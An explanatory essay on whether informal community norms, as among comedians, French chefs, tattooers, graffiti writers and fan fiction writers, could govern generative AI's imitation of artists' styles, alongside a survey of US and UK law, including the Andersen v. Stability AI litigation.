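# Can community norms rather than law govern how generative AI imitates creative styles?

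## What does the law leave unprotected, and what is a norm?

Style imitation means producing new work that people recognise as in a particular creator's manner, without reproducing any of that creator's works. Painters, cartoonists and novelists have long imitated one another. Generative AI models, which produce pictures, text or music in response to a written request (a prompt), now let people with no artistic training do it in seconds. Copyright generally protects particular works but not style, so creators who object have little direct recourse in court. Members of some creative professions, including comedy and cooking, have long punished copying that the law does not cover. They gossip about the copyist, shun him or stop giving him work. Whether informal rules like these could govern AI depends first on how much the law already covers.

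Greg Rutkowski, a Polish illustrator who paints dragons and battles for fantasy games, was one of the first artists to face AI imitation of their style. According to a complaint summarised in the Center for Art Law's *Artificial Intelligence and Artists' Intellectual Property*, Midjourney, a company that sells access to an image generator, advised users to "try invoking unique artists to get a unique style" and included Rutkowski's name in its list of suggestions. A group of artists, later including Rutkowski, brought the complaint against Midjourney and other companies, and Midjourney took the advice down two weeks after the artists first sued. In a comment that appears in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 1*, from July 2024, an anonymous artist wrote that the top Google result for the American artist Kelly McKernan was an AI-generated imitation of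 McKernan's style.

### How a model acquires a style

A developer, the company or group that trains a generative model, starts with a very large set of captioned pictures. Stable Diffusion, the model at the centre of the artists' lawsuit, was trained on pictures from LAION-5B, a list of web addresses for about five billion images. In the usual method, software adds random noise to a picture and then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it gets better at removing the noise, using the caption as a clue. After billions of rounds, the numbers encode which visual features tend to go with which words. Those words can include "dog", or "Greg Rutkowski" if enough captions carry his name, so nobody has to write down what makes a picture look like his. Mahajan, in *'Create an Image in ____ Style'*, points out that LAION's captions did name artists and schools of art.

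The simplest way to generate an image in an artist's style is to type the artist's name. Midjourney's chief executive, David Holz, once posted what he called the company's "style list", a spreadsheet of 4,700 artists.

A second route does not depend on the developer. Someone collects a few dozen pictures by one artist and uses them to train a small add-on file, called a style model, which shifts a general model's output towards that artist's style. The most common technique is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which a hobbyist can run on a home computer. It works for artists too obscure for the general model to have learned, and even after a developer has blocked an artist's name.

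A single imitation may involve several parties. The developer trains the general model. The maker of a style model chooses the artist and trains the add-on. A host, such as Hugging Face or Civitai, stores and distributes models that other people made. The prompter types the request, and a commercial buyer, such as a game studio, pays for the picture or puts it into a product. One freelancer can be maker, prompter and seller. DeviantArt, a site where artists share their work, is harder to place because it built its own generator on Stable Diffusion. When the artists sued, it argued that it had trained nothing, and that holding it liable would mean holding liable the millions of others who had downloaded the same software. The suit names only companies (Stability AI, Runway, Midjourney and DeviantArt), not the people who typed the prompts.

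### Idea and expression

American copyright law separates ideas, which anyone may use, from an author's particular expression of them. *When Style Becomes Substance* (Yi, 2026) gives the example that anyone may paint a tree with leaves, but the size, colour and shape of the tree in one painting belong to its painter. Courts usually treat style as an idea. In 2023, a federal court in California wrote, "Style, no matter how creative, is an idea", and the U.S. Copyright Office cites that case along with several others to the same effect.

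The Office gives two kinds of reason, one about boundaries and one about policy. On boundaries, the copyright scholar Pamela Samuelson told it that a style visible only by comparing several works is too abstract to own, and it is hard to say where Rutkowski's manner stops and fantasy painting in general begins. On policy, Google and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argued that later artists need to build on other people's styles. Google has an obvious interest in this argument, but it is much older than the company's image generators.

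Courts have sometimes considered style when deciding whether a picture infringes copyright. Saul Steinberg drew a *New Yorker* cover showing the world as seen from Manhattan, and the poster for the film *Moscow on the Hudson* used a similar view. The court found infringement, citing among other things the poster's "sketchy, whimsical style". Mahajan concludes that judges do weigh style when they compare pictures as wholes, and that "style is not copyrightable" is too hasty a defence of AI imitation. That seems a correct reading of the cases, but it helps Rutkowski little. Steinberg could point to a specific cover that the poster resembled, whereas a request for a castle in Rutkowski's manner may produce a picture that matches none of his paintings. If the output does reproduce protected elements of a particular painting, ordinary copyright law applies, whatever the prompt said.

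Training raises a separate question, because a developer must download the images in LAION-5B to train on them, and the artists say this copying infringes their rights. If they win, some ways of building an imitator will become unlawful or expensive. The imitation itself would still be legal, and a developer could in principle build an imitator in other ways, such as paying human imitators for training pictures.

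### Names, looks and identities

Because copyright fits so badly, the artists have also relied on law that protects commercial identity. They first sued under the right of publicity, a state-law right to control commercial use of one's identity. After an early dismissal, they replaced that claim with two under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, according to IPWatchdog's *California Court Issues Mixed Order in Pivotal AI Copyright Case* (2024).

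One of these claims is false endorsement. The artists argued that Midjourney's list of names, and a showcase of users' pictures with artists' names attached, would lead people to think the artists backed the product. The other claim concerns trade dress, the overall look by which buyers recognise who made a product. Five of the artists, including Rutkowski, each described a recurring set of visual elements. They argued that CLIP, a component of Midjourney's system that matches pictures with words, works as a database of those looks.

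In *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd* (2024), Judge William Orrick of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let both claims go ahead. A judge at that stage assumes that the plaintiffs' plausible allegations are true, so the order establishes only that the claims should be tested against evidence. Orrick wrote that the artists have no protection over "simple, cartoony drawings" or "gritty fantasy paintings", and he acknowledged a leading treatise's statement that courts have "almost uniformly said no" to trademark protection for an artist's style. He distinguished this case by how CLIP allegedly works, combined with Midjourney's use of the artists' names to promote its product. Without the names, much of that distinction would disappear. Both claims also depend on whether consumers are likely to be confused, and a buyer who knows that a machine made the picture may not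 be. A trade dress claim further requires that the public associate the look with one source, which favours famous artists.

The right of publicity might still cover more than the artists' first attempt suggests. A federal appeals court held that Ford had taken Bette Midler's identity by using a singer who imitated her voice in an advertisement, and later that Samsung had done the same to the television presenter Vanna White with a robot in a wig and gown. Yi argues that a recognisable artistic style is as much a part of someone's identity as a voice. But the advertisement and the robot evoked the performers themselves, whereas a dragon in Rutkowski's style depicts a dragon. Knowing Machines' *Is GenAI allowed to produce outputs*, a guide last updated in November 2025, makes the same distinction: publicity rights generally cover one's personhood and not the works one makes. Its short answer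 on whether AI may produce work in a human artist's style is "Probably yes."

That was still the American position in December 2026. The Copyright Office had declined in 2024 to recommend a federal right in style, though it left room to reconsider if existing law proved inadequate. The artists' case is nearly four years old and has no trial date. In September 2026 Judge Orrick moved the summary judgment hearing, at which he could decide claims without a trial, to 29 September 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026). The copyright claims continue against all four companies, and the Lanham Act claims continue only against Midjourney.

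Better-funded plaintiffs are also suing, but over other issues. Bloomberg Law's *Getty's AI Copyright Suit Survives Stability's Bid for Dismissal* (2026) reports that Getty Images won the right in April 2026 to pursue trademark claims against Stability AI, which concern Getty's brand. Disney, Warner Bros. and NBCUniversal are suing Midjourney for copyright infringement. Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reports that Midjourney is relying on a March 2026 Supreme Court ruling that limits when internet providers are liable for their customers' infringements. If courts extend that ruling to AI companies, it will be harder to hold developers or hosts liable for what users do.

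British artists have less legal protection than American ones, though official statements have been more sympathetic to them. Britain has no right of publicity, and its nearest equivalent, the action for passing off, helps only people with established goodwill. Witnesses told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that output "in the style of" an artist was one of the most acute harms of generative AI. In *AI, copyright and the creative industries* (2026), the committee asked for new protection against it, which the American office had declined to do. The government agreed that the law was out of date and promised a consultation on digital replicas, according to SCL's *Committee publishes government response to AI and copyright report* (2026). The consultation was due in the summer, but on 13 October the House of Commons Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee was still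 asking ministers when it would open, as its *AI and copyright* (2026) shows. The consultation may not help illustrators, since a digital replica is a copy of someone's face or voice. A Danish bill that the Lords committee considered has the same limit. It covers realistic imitations of a person's physical characteristics and of artists' performances, but not brushwork.

### Norms and the other ways of regulating conduct

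Most illustrators draw with the hand they write with, but this is only a regularity, because nobody minds the few who do not. A regularity becomes a norm when the members of a group expect it of one another and sanction anyone who departs from it, without calling on the state. The sanction may be gossip, exclusion or lost work. Perzanowski and Darling, who edited a collection of studies of creative communities that manage largely without intellectual property law, add guilt, a sanction that people impose on themselves. Guilt takes little effort to administer, but it works only on those who already accept the rule.

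The two editors compare norms with three other ways of regulating conduct, using phones in cinemas as their example. A legislature could make it an offence to use a phone there. The owner could build the cinema from materials that block the signal, which is regulation by technical design, or what the editors call architecture. Phone companies could charge extra for calls made near a cinema, so that the market would reduce the number of calls. Or the audience could enforce a norm by glaring at phone users and shushing them.

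These methods often depend on each other. The Alamo Drafthouse, a cinema in Austin, threw out a customer who kept texting, then played her furious voicemail to later audiences before the film. The cinema shamed her for breaking the audience's rule, but its power to remove her came from trespass law. A hybrid regime is an arrangement like this, in which a community supplies the rule while law, contracts or a business helps enforce it.

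All four already affect style imitation. The artists' lawsuit is an attempt to use the law. The market used to provide some unnoticed restraint, because a passable imitation took a skilled person hours of paid work. On the design side, OpenAI built its DALL·E 3 image generator to decline requests for the style of a living artist, and Microsoft let living artists ask it to limit images associated with their names. The U.S. Copyright Office mentions both measures in its case for leaving the law unchanged. But a filter on names works only inside the product that has it, so a style model running on someone's own machine has no such filter unless its user installs one.

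Artists who turned to norms would be doing what other creative communities already do. Some communities in the collection, such as French chefs, have no choice, because the law barely protects their recipes. Copyright does cover tattoo designs, but tattoo artists also rarely go to court and prefer to discipline one another. Perzanowski and Darling do not claim that either norms or strong intellectual property law strikes the best balance between rewarding creators and leaving material free for others. The law barely protects illustrators' styles either, but there is one large difference between them and chefs. People who copy recipes are usually chefs themselves, while the person typing Rutkowski's name may never have met an illustrator or cared what one thinks.

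## How do comedians and chefs stop copying without going to court?

Copyright protects the wording of a routine that a comedian has written down or recorded, so the comedian could in principle sue a rival who performs it. But when the law professors Oliar and Sprigman looked for copyright suits between rival comedians for *There's No Free Laugh (Anymore)* (2008), they found none. Comedians had sued a T-shirt maker, broadcasters and a film company, all of which could afford to pay damages.

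Comedians avoid court largely because of the money involved. At the time, a joke typically sold for $50 to $200, while a copyright lawyer charged roughly $150 to $1,000 an hour, and many comedians have too little to be worth suing. Joke thieves also usually keep the idea and change the wording, which copyright mostly allows, and they can always claim they thought of the joke themselves. One group of comedians who tried to form a guild paid lawyers for an opinion on joke theft, learned that copyright would be of little use, and disbanded soon afterwards.

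Comedians rely instead on a system of norms with its own ways of detecting, judging and punishing breaches. Oliar and Sprigman learned how it works from long telephone interviews with nineteen working comics, some well known and some not. They drew half of them at random from a list kept by Comedy Central, an American cable channel, and found the others through a MySpace group or personal contacts. Nineteen is a small share of the 3,000 or so comedians then working in the United States, and they do not claim that the group was representative. The interviewees may also have made their profession's rules sound tidier than they are. Still, they agreed on the main points, and their accounts matched what comedians had written elsewhere.

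### From suspicion to punishment

Comedians can detect stolen jokes with almost no effort. A club may put eight or ten of them on one bill, and they watch each other's sets out of curiosity and to check for material taken from themselves, their friends or the classics. Many do this several nights a week. Cruise ships and corporate events have fewer comics in the room, and interviewees believed theft was more common there.

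A comic who thinks a rival has taken a joke usually talks to him. He points out the similarities, explains how long and where he has been telling the joke, and may name people who saw it. This often settles the dispute. Sometimes the other comic admits that he picked up the joke without noticing, as a few of the interviewees had done themselves. If the two decide that each thought of it independently, which is easy to believe of jokes about the news or girlfriends, they bargain. They may agree not to tell it on the same bill or to tell it in different parts of the country, or one may drop it because the other tells it better or needs it more. Two comedians can settle the matter without deciding whether anyone copied, which a court would have to do.

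If talking fails, the injured comic complains to other people. Interviewees said that a reputation for theft hurt a comedian's standing among his peers more than anything else. Robin Williams, whom other comics had long accused of using their lines, told *Playboy* in 1992 that he avoided clubs because he was tired of the looks he got. Gossip takes little effort and spreads fast, but nobody checks whether it is true. One interviewee said that a single publicised accusation had done him "a tremendous amount of damage", although he had a tape of himself telling the joke before the supposed victim did.

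The next step is a refusal to deal, where others stop working with, buying from, booking or sharing with the offender. Several interviewees knew of comics who had told a club that they would not appear on the same night as a known thief. One refusal is a nuisance to the club, but if enough comedians refuse, the thief becomes hard to book.

Bookers are gatekeepers who control access to income or an audience. Many of them used to be comics and dislike thieves for their own reasons. One interviewee imagined a known thief trying to get the middle slot at the Funny Bone, a club in Omaha. The club's booking agent would probably have heard about him and would not take his call, and he would end up in a bar that has comedy on Tuesdays and karaoke on Wednesdays. But some club owners overlook theft by a comic who fills the room, so refusing to book thieves works badly against anyone more popular than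 his victim.

Some comedians go further than refusing to work with a thief. One interviewee found out that another comic had performed ten minutes of his act, word for word, at a club in Akron. He told the owner, then went on stage, explained to the audience what had happened and performed the material himself. The club fired the other comic and never had him back. Some clubs flash a light to warn the comedian on stage that a known thief has come in, so that he can switch to old material or chat with the front row until the thief leaves.

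A few comedians have hit people they accused of stealing their jokes. George Lopez boasted on Howard Stern's radio show in 2005 that he had slammed Carlos Mencia, a television comedian, against a wall and punched him for using thirteen minutes of his material. Mencia confirmed that Lopez had punched him but denied stealing the material. None of the nineteen interviewees had taken part in a fight over a joke or seen one, though many had heard stories, and some said they understood the temptation. Oliar and Sprigman found no sign that any comedian attacked over a joke had gone to the police.

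### Who owns a joke

Comedians' rules of ownership differ from copyright law in several ways, most of which make them stricter. The main difference is that comedians protect ideas. One interviewee said anyone may write a joke about people having sex in a church, because the idea is so general. But if a priest catches the couple, both the joke and the idea behind it belong to whoever thought of it first. A copyist can often avoid infringing copyright by changing the wording, but that doesn't make the copying acceptable under comedians' rules.

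Comedians also have their own rule for jokes that two of them write together. Unless they agreed otherwise beforehand, the one who supplied the premise, the situation the joke starts from, owns the whole joke, even if the other supplied the punchline. Copyright law would instead make them joint authors, each with a share.

Copyright law requires a signed document to transfer ownership, but among comedians, someone who pays for a joke owns it even if the agreement was only spoken. The writer may no longer perform the joke, and one interviewee did not even let his writers tell anyone which jokes they had sold him.

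When two comics have been telling much the same joke, the first to tell it on television usually keeps it. Under copyright, by contrast, two authors who independently write the same thing each own what they wrote. The comedians' rule is partly practical, because once one of them has told the joke on television, audiences will assume the other stole it, even if that isn't true. Ownership among comedians also doesn't expire. Interviewees thought it was never acceptable to perform another comedian's material, whereas a copyright generally ends seventy years after the author's death.

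Oliar and Sprigman explain this crudeness by arguing that enforcement without courts only works if everyone can tell who owns what. Under joint ownership, a comic who objected to a performance could never be sure that the other author had not given the performer permission. Sole ownership is clearer, but somewhat unfair to the person who wrote the punchline.

Comedians are less certain about exceptions. They tend to go easy on beginners, who perform to small crowds and are still developing their own style. They disagree about whether naming the joke's author on stage excuses using it. Williams used to send a cheque when someone complained. Most interviewees objected to this practice of stealing first and paying later, though many of them admitted they would cash the cheque.

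### Joe Rogan and Carlos Mencia

The best-known case went badly for the accuser at first. In February 2007, Joe Rogan, then known as the host of *Fear Factor*, called Mencia a joke thief in front of an audience at the Comedy Store in Los Angeles. Mencia had his own Comedy Central show, *Mind of Mencia*. LAist's *Joe Rogan Banned From The Comedy Store* quoted the account Rogan posted on his website at the time. By that account, Rogan was introducing the next comic, who opened for Mencia on tour, and referred to Mencia as "Menstealia", a nickname that comics at the club already used. Mencia was in the room, and he came up and took the microphone. They had a long shouting match, in which other comics mostly took Rogan's side.

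The comedian Ari Shaffir accused Carlos Mencia of stealing his joke about a wall on the Mexican border. In the joke, America wants to build a wall to keep Mexicans out, but who is going to build it? There is a recording of Shaffir telling it in March 2004. Mencia told a version in January 2006, and D.L. Hughley and George Lopez told theirs later that year. Shaffir said in the Los Angeles Times' *Funny, that was my joke* that he had seen Mencia watching him do the joke at a club in Pasadena. Mencia denied stealing it and pointed out that Shaffir had accused none of the others. Todd Jackson, a comedy blogger who had compared the four versions, thought the charge was impossible to prove.

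Another of Mencia's routines looked worse for him. In it, a father trains his son for years to be a football star, only for the son to greet his mother when the television cameras find him. Bill Cosby had released a very similar routine in 1983, which Mencia said he had not seen until after he recorded his own. All the comics Oliar and Sprigman interviewed considered Mencia's routine theft, but the two professors, as lawyers, thought a jury could go either way on copyright infringement.

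The Comedy Store stopped booking Rogan after Mencia complained, according to Rogan, that he would feel physically threatened working with him. Gersh, the agency that represented both men, also dropped Rogan, though Mencia denied pressuring it. Primetimer's *Joe Rogan gets banned over Carlos Mencia beef* reports that Rogan, in a later documentary, cited these losses as the reason other comedians keep quiet. Rogan was performing at a rival club within days, and he told TV Guide that he had found another agent "in five minutes". Shaffir, whose joke was at issue, was much less famous and would probably have found it harder to recover from such losses.

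A friend of Rogan's had filmed the argument. Rogan posted it online, edited together with clips of Mencia's jokes next to earlier versions by other comedians, according to TheWrap's *Joe Rogan, a Cancel Culture Critic, Called Out by Carlos Mencia*. By September 2008 people had watched videos of the dispute more than two million times. The University of Virginia (2008) credits the video with helping to prompt a study by two law professors, Oliar and Sprigman. Comedians had mixed feelings about the publicity. SHECKYmagazine, a comedy blog, wrote that Rogan's action would keep comics more honest but that it was better to confront a thief one-on-one, without involving the media.

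It is hard to say how much the video harmed Mencia. More than a year after the argument, Live Nation Entertainment's *Bud Light Presents Carlos Mencia at Close Range* (2008) announced that he would tour 80 American cities and that his show, averaging about 1.5 million viewers, would return for a fourth season. The show broadcast its last episode that year. TheWrap, summarising a *New York Times* profile of Rogan, describes the video as having ruined Mencia's career. Damage that built up slowly would fit these dates, but networks drop comedies for many reasons. Comedians' ordinary sanctions are supposed to stop an offender from working straight away, and the video did not do that.

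Mencia may also have been an easy target. The sociologist Patrick Reilly studied accusations of joke theft, and Marginal Revolution's *Which comics are accused of joke theft?* (2018) reprints his summary. He found that comedians whose peers saw them as inauthentic were open to accusations even in borderline cases. The most exposed had commercial success but little respect from other comics, which is a fair description of Mencia in 2007. Reilly concluded that norms work less as fixed rules than as a way of framing what someone has done. If he is right, comedians' sanctions depend partly on how popular the accused is with other comics, and two people who told the same borderline joke could be treated very differently.

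Lawsuits over jokes have remained rare since 2008. Robert Kaseberg, a comedy writer, sued the television host Conan O'Brien in 2015 over several topical jokes, and a federal judge allowed the case to go ahead, as KQED reported. Kaseberg also sued the broadcaster TBS and its owner Time Warner, so his case fits the older pattern of suing businesses with money. In a British case from 2021, Darius Davies accused another comic, Kae Kurd, of stealing material, and Kurd sued him for libel. Plagiarism Today's *When Joke Theft Becomes Serious* (2021) points out that Davies had done what comedians normally do, first trying to settle the matter directly and then shaming Kurd in public. Kurd's decision to sue was unusual, but comedians who punish copying through gossip are making statements that damage someone's livelihood, and such statements can lead to lawsuits.

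### What French chefs expect of one another

The law protects chefs less than it protects comedians. Copyright does not cover a list of ingredients or a cooking method, and a new dish seldom meets the novelty requirement for a patent. A chef could use trade secret law to protect a technique that diners never see. Some chefs write to a former cook's new employer to say that the cook may not reveal what he learned, but they very rarely go to court.

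The innovation researchers Fauchart and von Hippel studied what chefs did instead of going to court in *Norms-Based Intellectual Property Systems* (2008), which Perzanowski and Darling later included in their collection. They began by interviewing ten accomplished chefs who worked near Paris, seven of whom had Michelin stars. Inspectors award stars partly for new and creative recipes, and a restaurant that loses one can lose as much as half its sales, so a good recipe is very valuable to the chef who invents it.

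All ten chefs described the same three unwritten norms. The first is that a chef must not copy another's recipe exactly. Creative variations are acceptable. The chefs could not specify how different a variation has to be, but they believed they could recognize a copy. One said of anybody who copied exactly, "We will not talk to this chef anymore."

Chefs often ask one another for help with a recipe, and the second norm is that a chef who receives an answer must not pass it on without permission, even if the person answering didn't ask for secrecy. This lets a chef share information with one colleague without sharing it with the whole profession, much as a confidentiality contract would.

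Under the third norm, a chef must credit a recipe's author. One interviewee gave the researchers a letter from a famous chef to a former employee who had cooked the chef's recipes on television without mentioning him. The chef began by writing what a pleasure it was to see the former employee there, then accused him of "a rare ingratitude". The chef also sent copies to several colleagues so that the former employee's friends and potential employers in the business would know.

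Credit makes it worthwhile for chefs to share recipes. Chefs who answered the researchers' questionnaire were most willing to publish their most valuable recipes, in a book or on television, because a famous dish attracts customers to the person known to have invented it. Some cookbooks are really meant for other chefs. If an imitator publishes a recipe first, its inventor may include it in a book to tell them who created it, which resembles the comedians' rule about television.

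### Do chefs really punish copyists?

People often say they would shun a cheat but then do nothing, so Fauchart and von Hippel looked for evidence of punishment in how chefs treat requests for information. They mailed questionnaires to 485 chefs listed in the Michelin guide; 104 replied, and 94 gave usable answers. Nine in ten had received at least one request from a colleague in the past year.

Each chef answered the same questions about the last time he had given a colleague the information and the last time he had refused, including how likely the colleague was to break each of the three norms. If chefs punish by withholding information, they should rate the colleagues they refused as more likely to break the norms than the ones they helped. They did so for all three norms, and the pattern was strongest when the information was valuable.

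| What the chef expected of the colleague | p-value | Sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Would not copy the recipe exactly | below 0.0035 | 61 |
| Would ask permission before passing the information on | below 0.063 | 65 |
| Would credit the chef as author | below 0.014 | 72 |

A p-value is the probability of finding a difference at least this large if chefs' expectations had nothing to do with their decisions. Researchers conventionally want it below 0.05. The results for exact copying and credit meet that standard. The result for secrets narrowly misses it, although Fauchart and von Hippel describe all three as significant. They also used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. Two-tailed tests would roughly double each p-value, which would leave exact copying and credit below 0.05 and put secrets further above it.

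The bigger uncertainty is whether chefs who refuse a likely copyist are punishing him or just protecting their own recipes. Fauchart and von Hippel reply that it makes no difference, because the copyist loses access either way. That is true when the chef himself is at risk, but it is less convincing when the person asking once wronged another chef and poses no danger to this one. Self-interest gives the chef no reason to turn him away, so a norm depends on chefs who will do it anyway.

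Chefs may also have refused to help a colleague first and decided afterwards that he was untrustworthy. The researchers scattered the relevant questions among others and did not mention norms in their covering letter, which reduces this problem but does not remove it. They had no information on how the colleagues behaved. Nearly four in five of the chefs they wrote to did not reply, and those who care most about copying may have been the most likely to answer. Most importantly, the study measured who received help, not how much copying went on, so it shows that chefs have a working sanction but not how many copyists it deters. A later experiment with Italian chefs gives firmer evidence of what makes chefs share or refuse.

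Shaming is easier to observe because it happens in public. In March 2006 a member of eGullet, an online forum for chefs and keen diners, noticed that dishes on the website of Interlude, a restaurant in Melbourne, looked identical to dishes at famous American restaurants. Interlude's chef, Robin Wickens, removed the photographs. He replied on the forum that he had learned new techniques while working at Alinea in Chicago, and that people were bound to imitate and develop them. Most respondents condemned him, and some joked about how little developing he had done. The site's managers closed the discussion after five days, newspapers reported the story, and Wickens wrote to apologize to the chefs of Alinea and of WD-50 in New York for not crediting them. Alinea's co-owner agreed that he had no legal case against Wickens.

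Fauchart and von Hippel contrast those five days with American intellectual property suits, which can take years and cost millions of dollars. But the forum could not award Alinea any money, and the outcome depended on Wickens caring what other chefs thought of him.

### What makes both regimes work

Wickens did care, and so do most comedians, because in both professions a good name among colleagues is worth money. Chefs with a reputation can move to a luxury hotel, sell books or put their name on prepared food. An established comic's recommendation leads to club dates and television for young comics. Oliar and Sprigman's interviewees also badly wanted other comedians to admire them, and several called the profession a tribe, although its members live all over the country and many will never meet.

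Colleagues must also be able to see the copying. Comedians perform in front of each other and release recordings, and a restaurant serves its dishes to anyone who books a table. A famous chef may not have to complain. "The community knows my style and can recognize when someone is copying me," one told the researchers. Colleagues' expertise matters because most of a comedy audience does not know or care who wrote a joke, and a diner in Melbourne may never have eaten the original dish in Chicago.

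Lastly, the group must be able to refuse the copyist something he wants. For chefs, this is the part of a recipe that a diner cannot work out from the plate. About three-quarters of the chefs who answered the questionnaire said that other chefs would struggle to reproduce at least a quarter of their recipes without help. Other chefs may therefore refuse to help a chef who has copied a dish he ate. For comedians, it is a place on the bill, which they control only through the people who book the clubs.

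Refusing can also hurt the person who refuses. Of 68 chefs who described turning a colleague down, 23 expected him to be less willing to help them in future, and only two expected him to be more willing. Chefs can usually accept this because they have other colleagues to ask. A comic who refuses to share a bill with a joke thief may lose the night's work if the club keeps the thief. Rogan lost a club and an agent at the same time.

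Sanctions of this kind do not affect copyists who want nothing from the group. Fauchart and von Hippel give the example of mass-market clothing companies, which quickly produce cheap versions of high-fashion designs. By their account, the law protects clothing designs no better than recipes. The companies presumably do not see themselves as part of the designers' community, and they do not ask designers for advice, so a designer's refusal to speak to them has little effect.

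## Do these norms protect a style, or only a particular work?

Comedians and chefs punish people who copy a particular joke or dish. Even the comedians' rule against taking a premise protects one joke at a time, whereas a style extends across all of a person's work. To cite other creative communities as a precedent, artists such as Rutkowski need ones whose members punish imitation of a style.

### Tattooing

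Tattooers make a good comparison for illustrators because they also draw pictures to order. In *Tattoo Norms*, Perzanowski (2013) asked tattooers across the United States what they count as copying. He conducted only 14 interviews, but the tattooers agreed firmly on some points and disagreed openly on others, so they don't seem to have been repeating an official position.

A custom tattooer draws a new design for each client, and everybody Perzanowski interviewed thought it wrong to trace another tattooer's custom design. They called people who did so "the lowest of the low". They also looked down on tattooers who redraw a design but keep its subject, composition and style. In one of Perzanowski's examples, a copyist reproduced all of a tattoo by Guen Douglas, including its position on the body. Another copyist changed the colours and the text, but Perzanowski thinks most tattooers would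 still call the result a copy.

Tattooers also refuse to repeat their own custom designs on new clients. One had tattooed a rock star with a design containing his daughter's name. When the man's wife later asked for the same tattoo, the tattooer told her to get her husband's permission first.

Perzanowski found that tattooers generally treat subject matter and style as "free for the taking". Traditional American tattooers all draw swallows, anchors and roses with bold outlines and bright colours, and nobody can claim them. One interviewee said that when a respected tattooer has pioneered a style, others have to follow it to find their own. Taking a style alone therefore breaks no rule, but style counts as evidence when a tattooer has also taken the subject and composition, much as the court treated it in Steinberg's case over the *New Yorker* cover.

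The interviewees described a grey area between tracing and following a common style. "There isn't a line until someone draws it," one said, adding that this happens only after the fact. When a client brings in a photograph, some tattooers reduce the risk by asking what he likes about it, perhaps the blue or the shadows, and then drawing something new. Others refuse to look at it.

Tattooers also have a stock of designs for anyone to use, called flash, which shops display on their walls. A set of five to ten sheets costs roughly $50 to $250. The buyer may change the designs and tattoo them on any number of clients, but may not photocopy the sheets for other shops. None of the interviewees could remember anyone explaining these rules to them.

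Tattooers are much more relaxed about copying artists who are not tattooers. All the interviewees had based a tattoo on a piece of fine or commercial art. "Van Gogh can't tattoo Starry Night on you but I can," one said. They argued that translating a painting onto skin by hand is more than reproduction, and showed little concern for the painter's rights. Under these norms, Rutkowski would have no grounds for complaint if a tattooer copied one of his paintings onto a client's back.

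Some tattooers object to imitation of their style, mainly when it costs them money. One described colleagues who worry about "a guy down the street" doing the same kind of style for $20 less. Others dismissed this worry because most copyists work in another city and the best-known tattooers are booked months ahead anyway. Illustrators who sell online have more reason to worry, since they compete with imitators everywhere.

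### Graffiti

Graffiti writers provide the strongest evidence that norms can protect a style. They paint a chosen name in elaborate lettering, whereas street artists mostly paint images. For *Painting on Walls*, Iljadica interviewed members of both groups, mostly in London, in 2010 and 2011. Writers call copying "biting", and the term covers copying another writer's lettering style as well as their name. A writer who paints his own name in someone else's style therefore breaks the rule, even if he reproduces none of that person's pieces.

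The interviewees justified the rule by saying that a style expresses the individual who developed it and that a copyist takes advantage of years of someone else's work. Illustrators say much the same about AI. Bonadio's *Graffiti, street art and Copyright* describes how victims of biting paint over the imitation or publicise it on social media to shame the imitator.

But graffiti writers don't object to every resemblance. According to *Book Review* (Bonadio, 2017), which discusses Iljadica's book on the same research, all writers are free to use arrows, crowns and halos. The New York writer Stay High, who made the halo famous in the 1970s, borrowed it from the television series *The Saint*. Writers may copy one another in their sketchbooks to learn, but in public they must add something to the existing styles. Iljadica notes that a tiny change in the angle of a letter can make a piece original,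 even if an untrained eye would miss it. The rule therefore protects a personal style quite narrowly, and only other writers can apply it.

Graffiti writers may also be stricter than tattooers because they paint their own names, mainly to win fame among other writers, so a lettering style works much like a signature. Some illustrators' styles also identify them, as Rutkowski's may, but a common fantasy style does not identify any one illustrator.

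Even street artists and graffiti writers disagree about how much copying matters. The IPKat's *Book review* (2023) describes a later book of interviews by Bonadio, in which some of them took appropriation of their art as flattery or homage, especially when the borrower acknowledged the source. Street artists also seem to have weaker rules than graffiti writers. One told Iljadica that he might just have to paint something else if somebody kept copying his character.

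### Fan fiction

Fan fiction writers make up new stories about characters from existing films, books and television programmes, so they can hardly object to borrowing itself. Tushnet, a law professor who helped found the Organization for Transformative Works, the non-profit that runs the fan fiction site Archive of Our Own, describes their rules in *Architecture and Morality*. Fans disagree about a great deal, she reports, but they consistently demand credit and condemn plagiarism, because credit is the only reward most of them get. They can leave the source unstated when everyone knows it, as with "Use the Force, Luke!" In *Payment in Credit*, Tushnet (2007) had earlier discussed credit as an alternative to a veto, with fans asking borrowers to name them rather than seek permission.

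Fans are less generous with one another's stories. Fiesler (2015), drawing on 33 interviews with people who make fanworks or remixes, found that fans expect people to get explicit permission before remixing another fan's work, even though fair use, the American exception to copyright, requires none. Tushnet describes more disagreement. When a group of *Stargate Atlantis* fans invited people to rewrite existing fan stories, with credit, some argued that fan authors deserved more control than television companies because fans earned nothing from their stories. Others found this hypocritical. Archive of Our Own compromised by letting someone who builds on another fan's story ask for a link from the original, which its author can accept or decline.

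Fan norms also cover sales. In *Creativity, Copyright, and Close-Knit Communities*, Fiesler and Bruckman (2019) interviewed 15 fans and found that they accepted the sale of fan art but not of fan fiction. Tushnet suggests one reason for the objection to selling fan fiction. Fans post stories as gifts, and readers respond with praise and comments, so an author who takes a story down, changes the names and sells it seems to be taking back a gift. *Fifty Shades of Grey*, for example, began as *Twilight* fan fiction.

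Neither Tushnet nor Fiesler and Bruckman report a rule against writing in another fan's style. Tushnet mentions a wave of stories in the third person and present tense, followed by a backlash. She treats this as a change of taste, and no one seems to have accused the later writers of theft.

### Theatre and fashion

Professional directors and designers in New York rarely copy one another's productions, although no court has resolved whether copyright covers a director's staging. Gerald Gutierrez directed *The Most Happy Fella* on Broadway in 1992. Two years later a production near Chicago used his actors' movements and his rearrangement of the scenes, and he sued. The theatre settled by paying him and acknowledging his contribution in an advertisement in *Variety*, the entertainment trade paper.

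Theatre people may also object when someone takes a single striking idea. Sammi Cannold's 2019 production of *Evita* in New York opened with a hanging ball gown. She has said she would be upset if another director used it, but would complain to friends rather than sue. Far from New York, community theatres copy Broadway designs freely. In each of these examples, the later production takes something from an identifiable earlier one. Directing in someone else's general manner does not seem to start such disputes.

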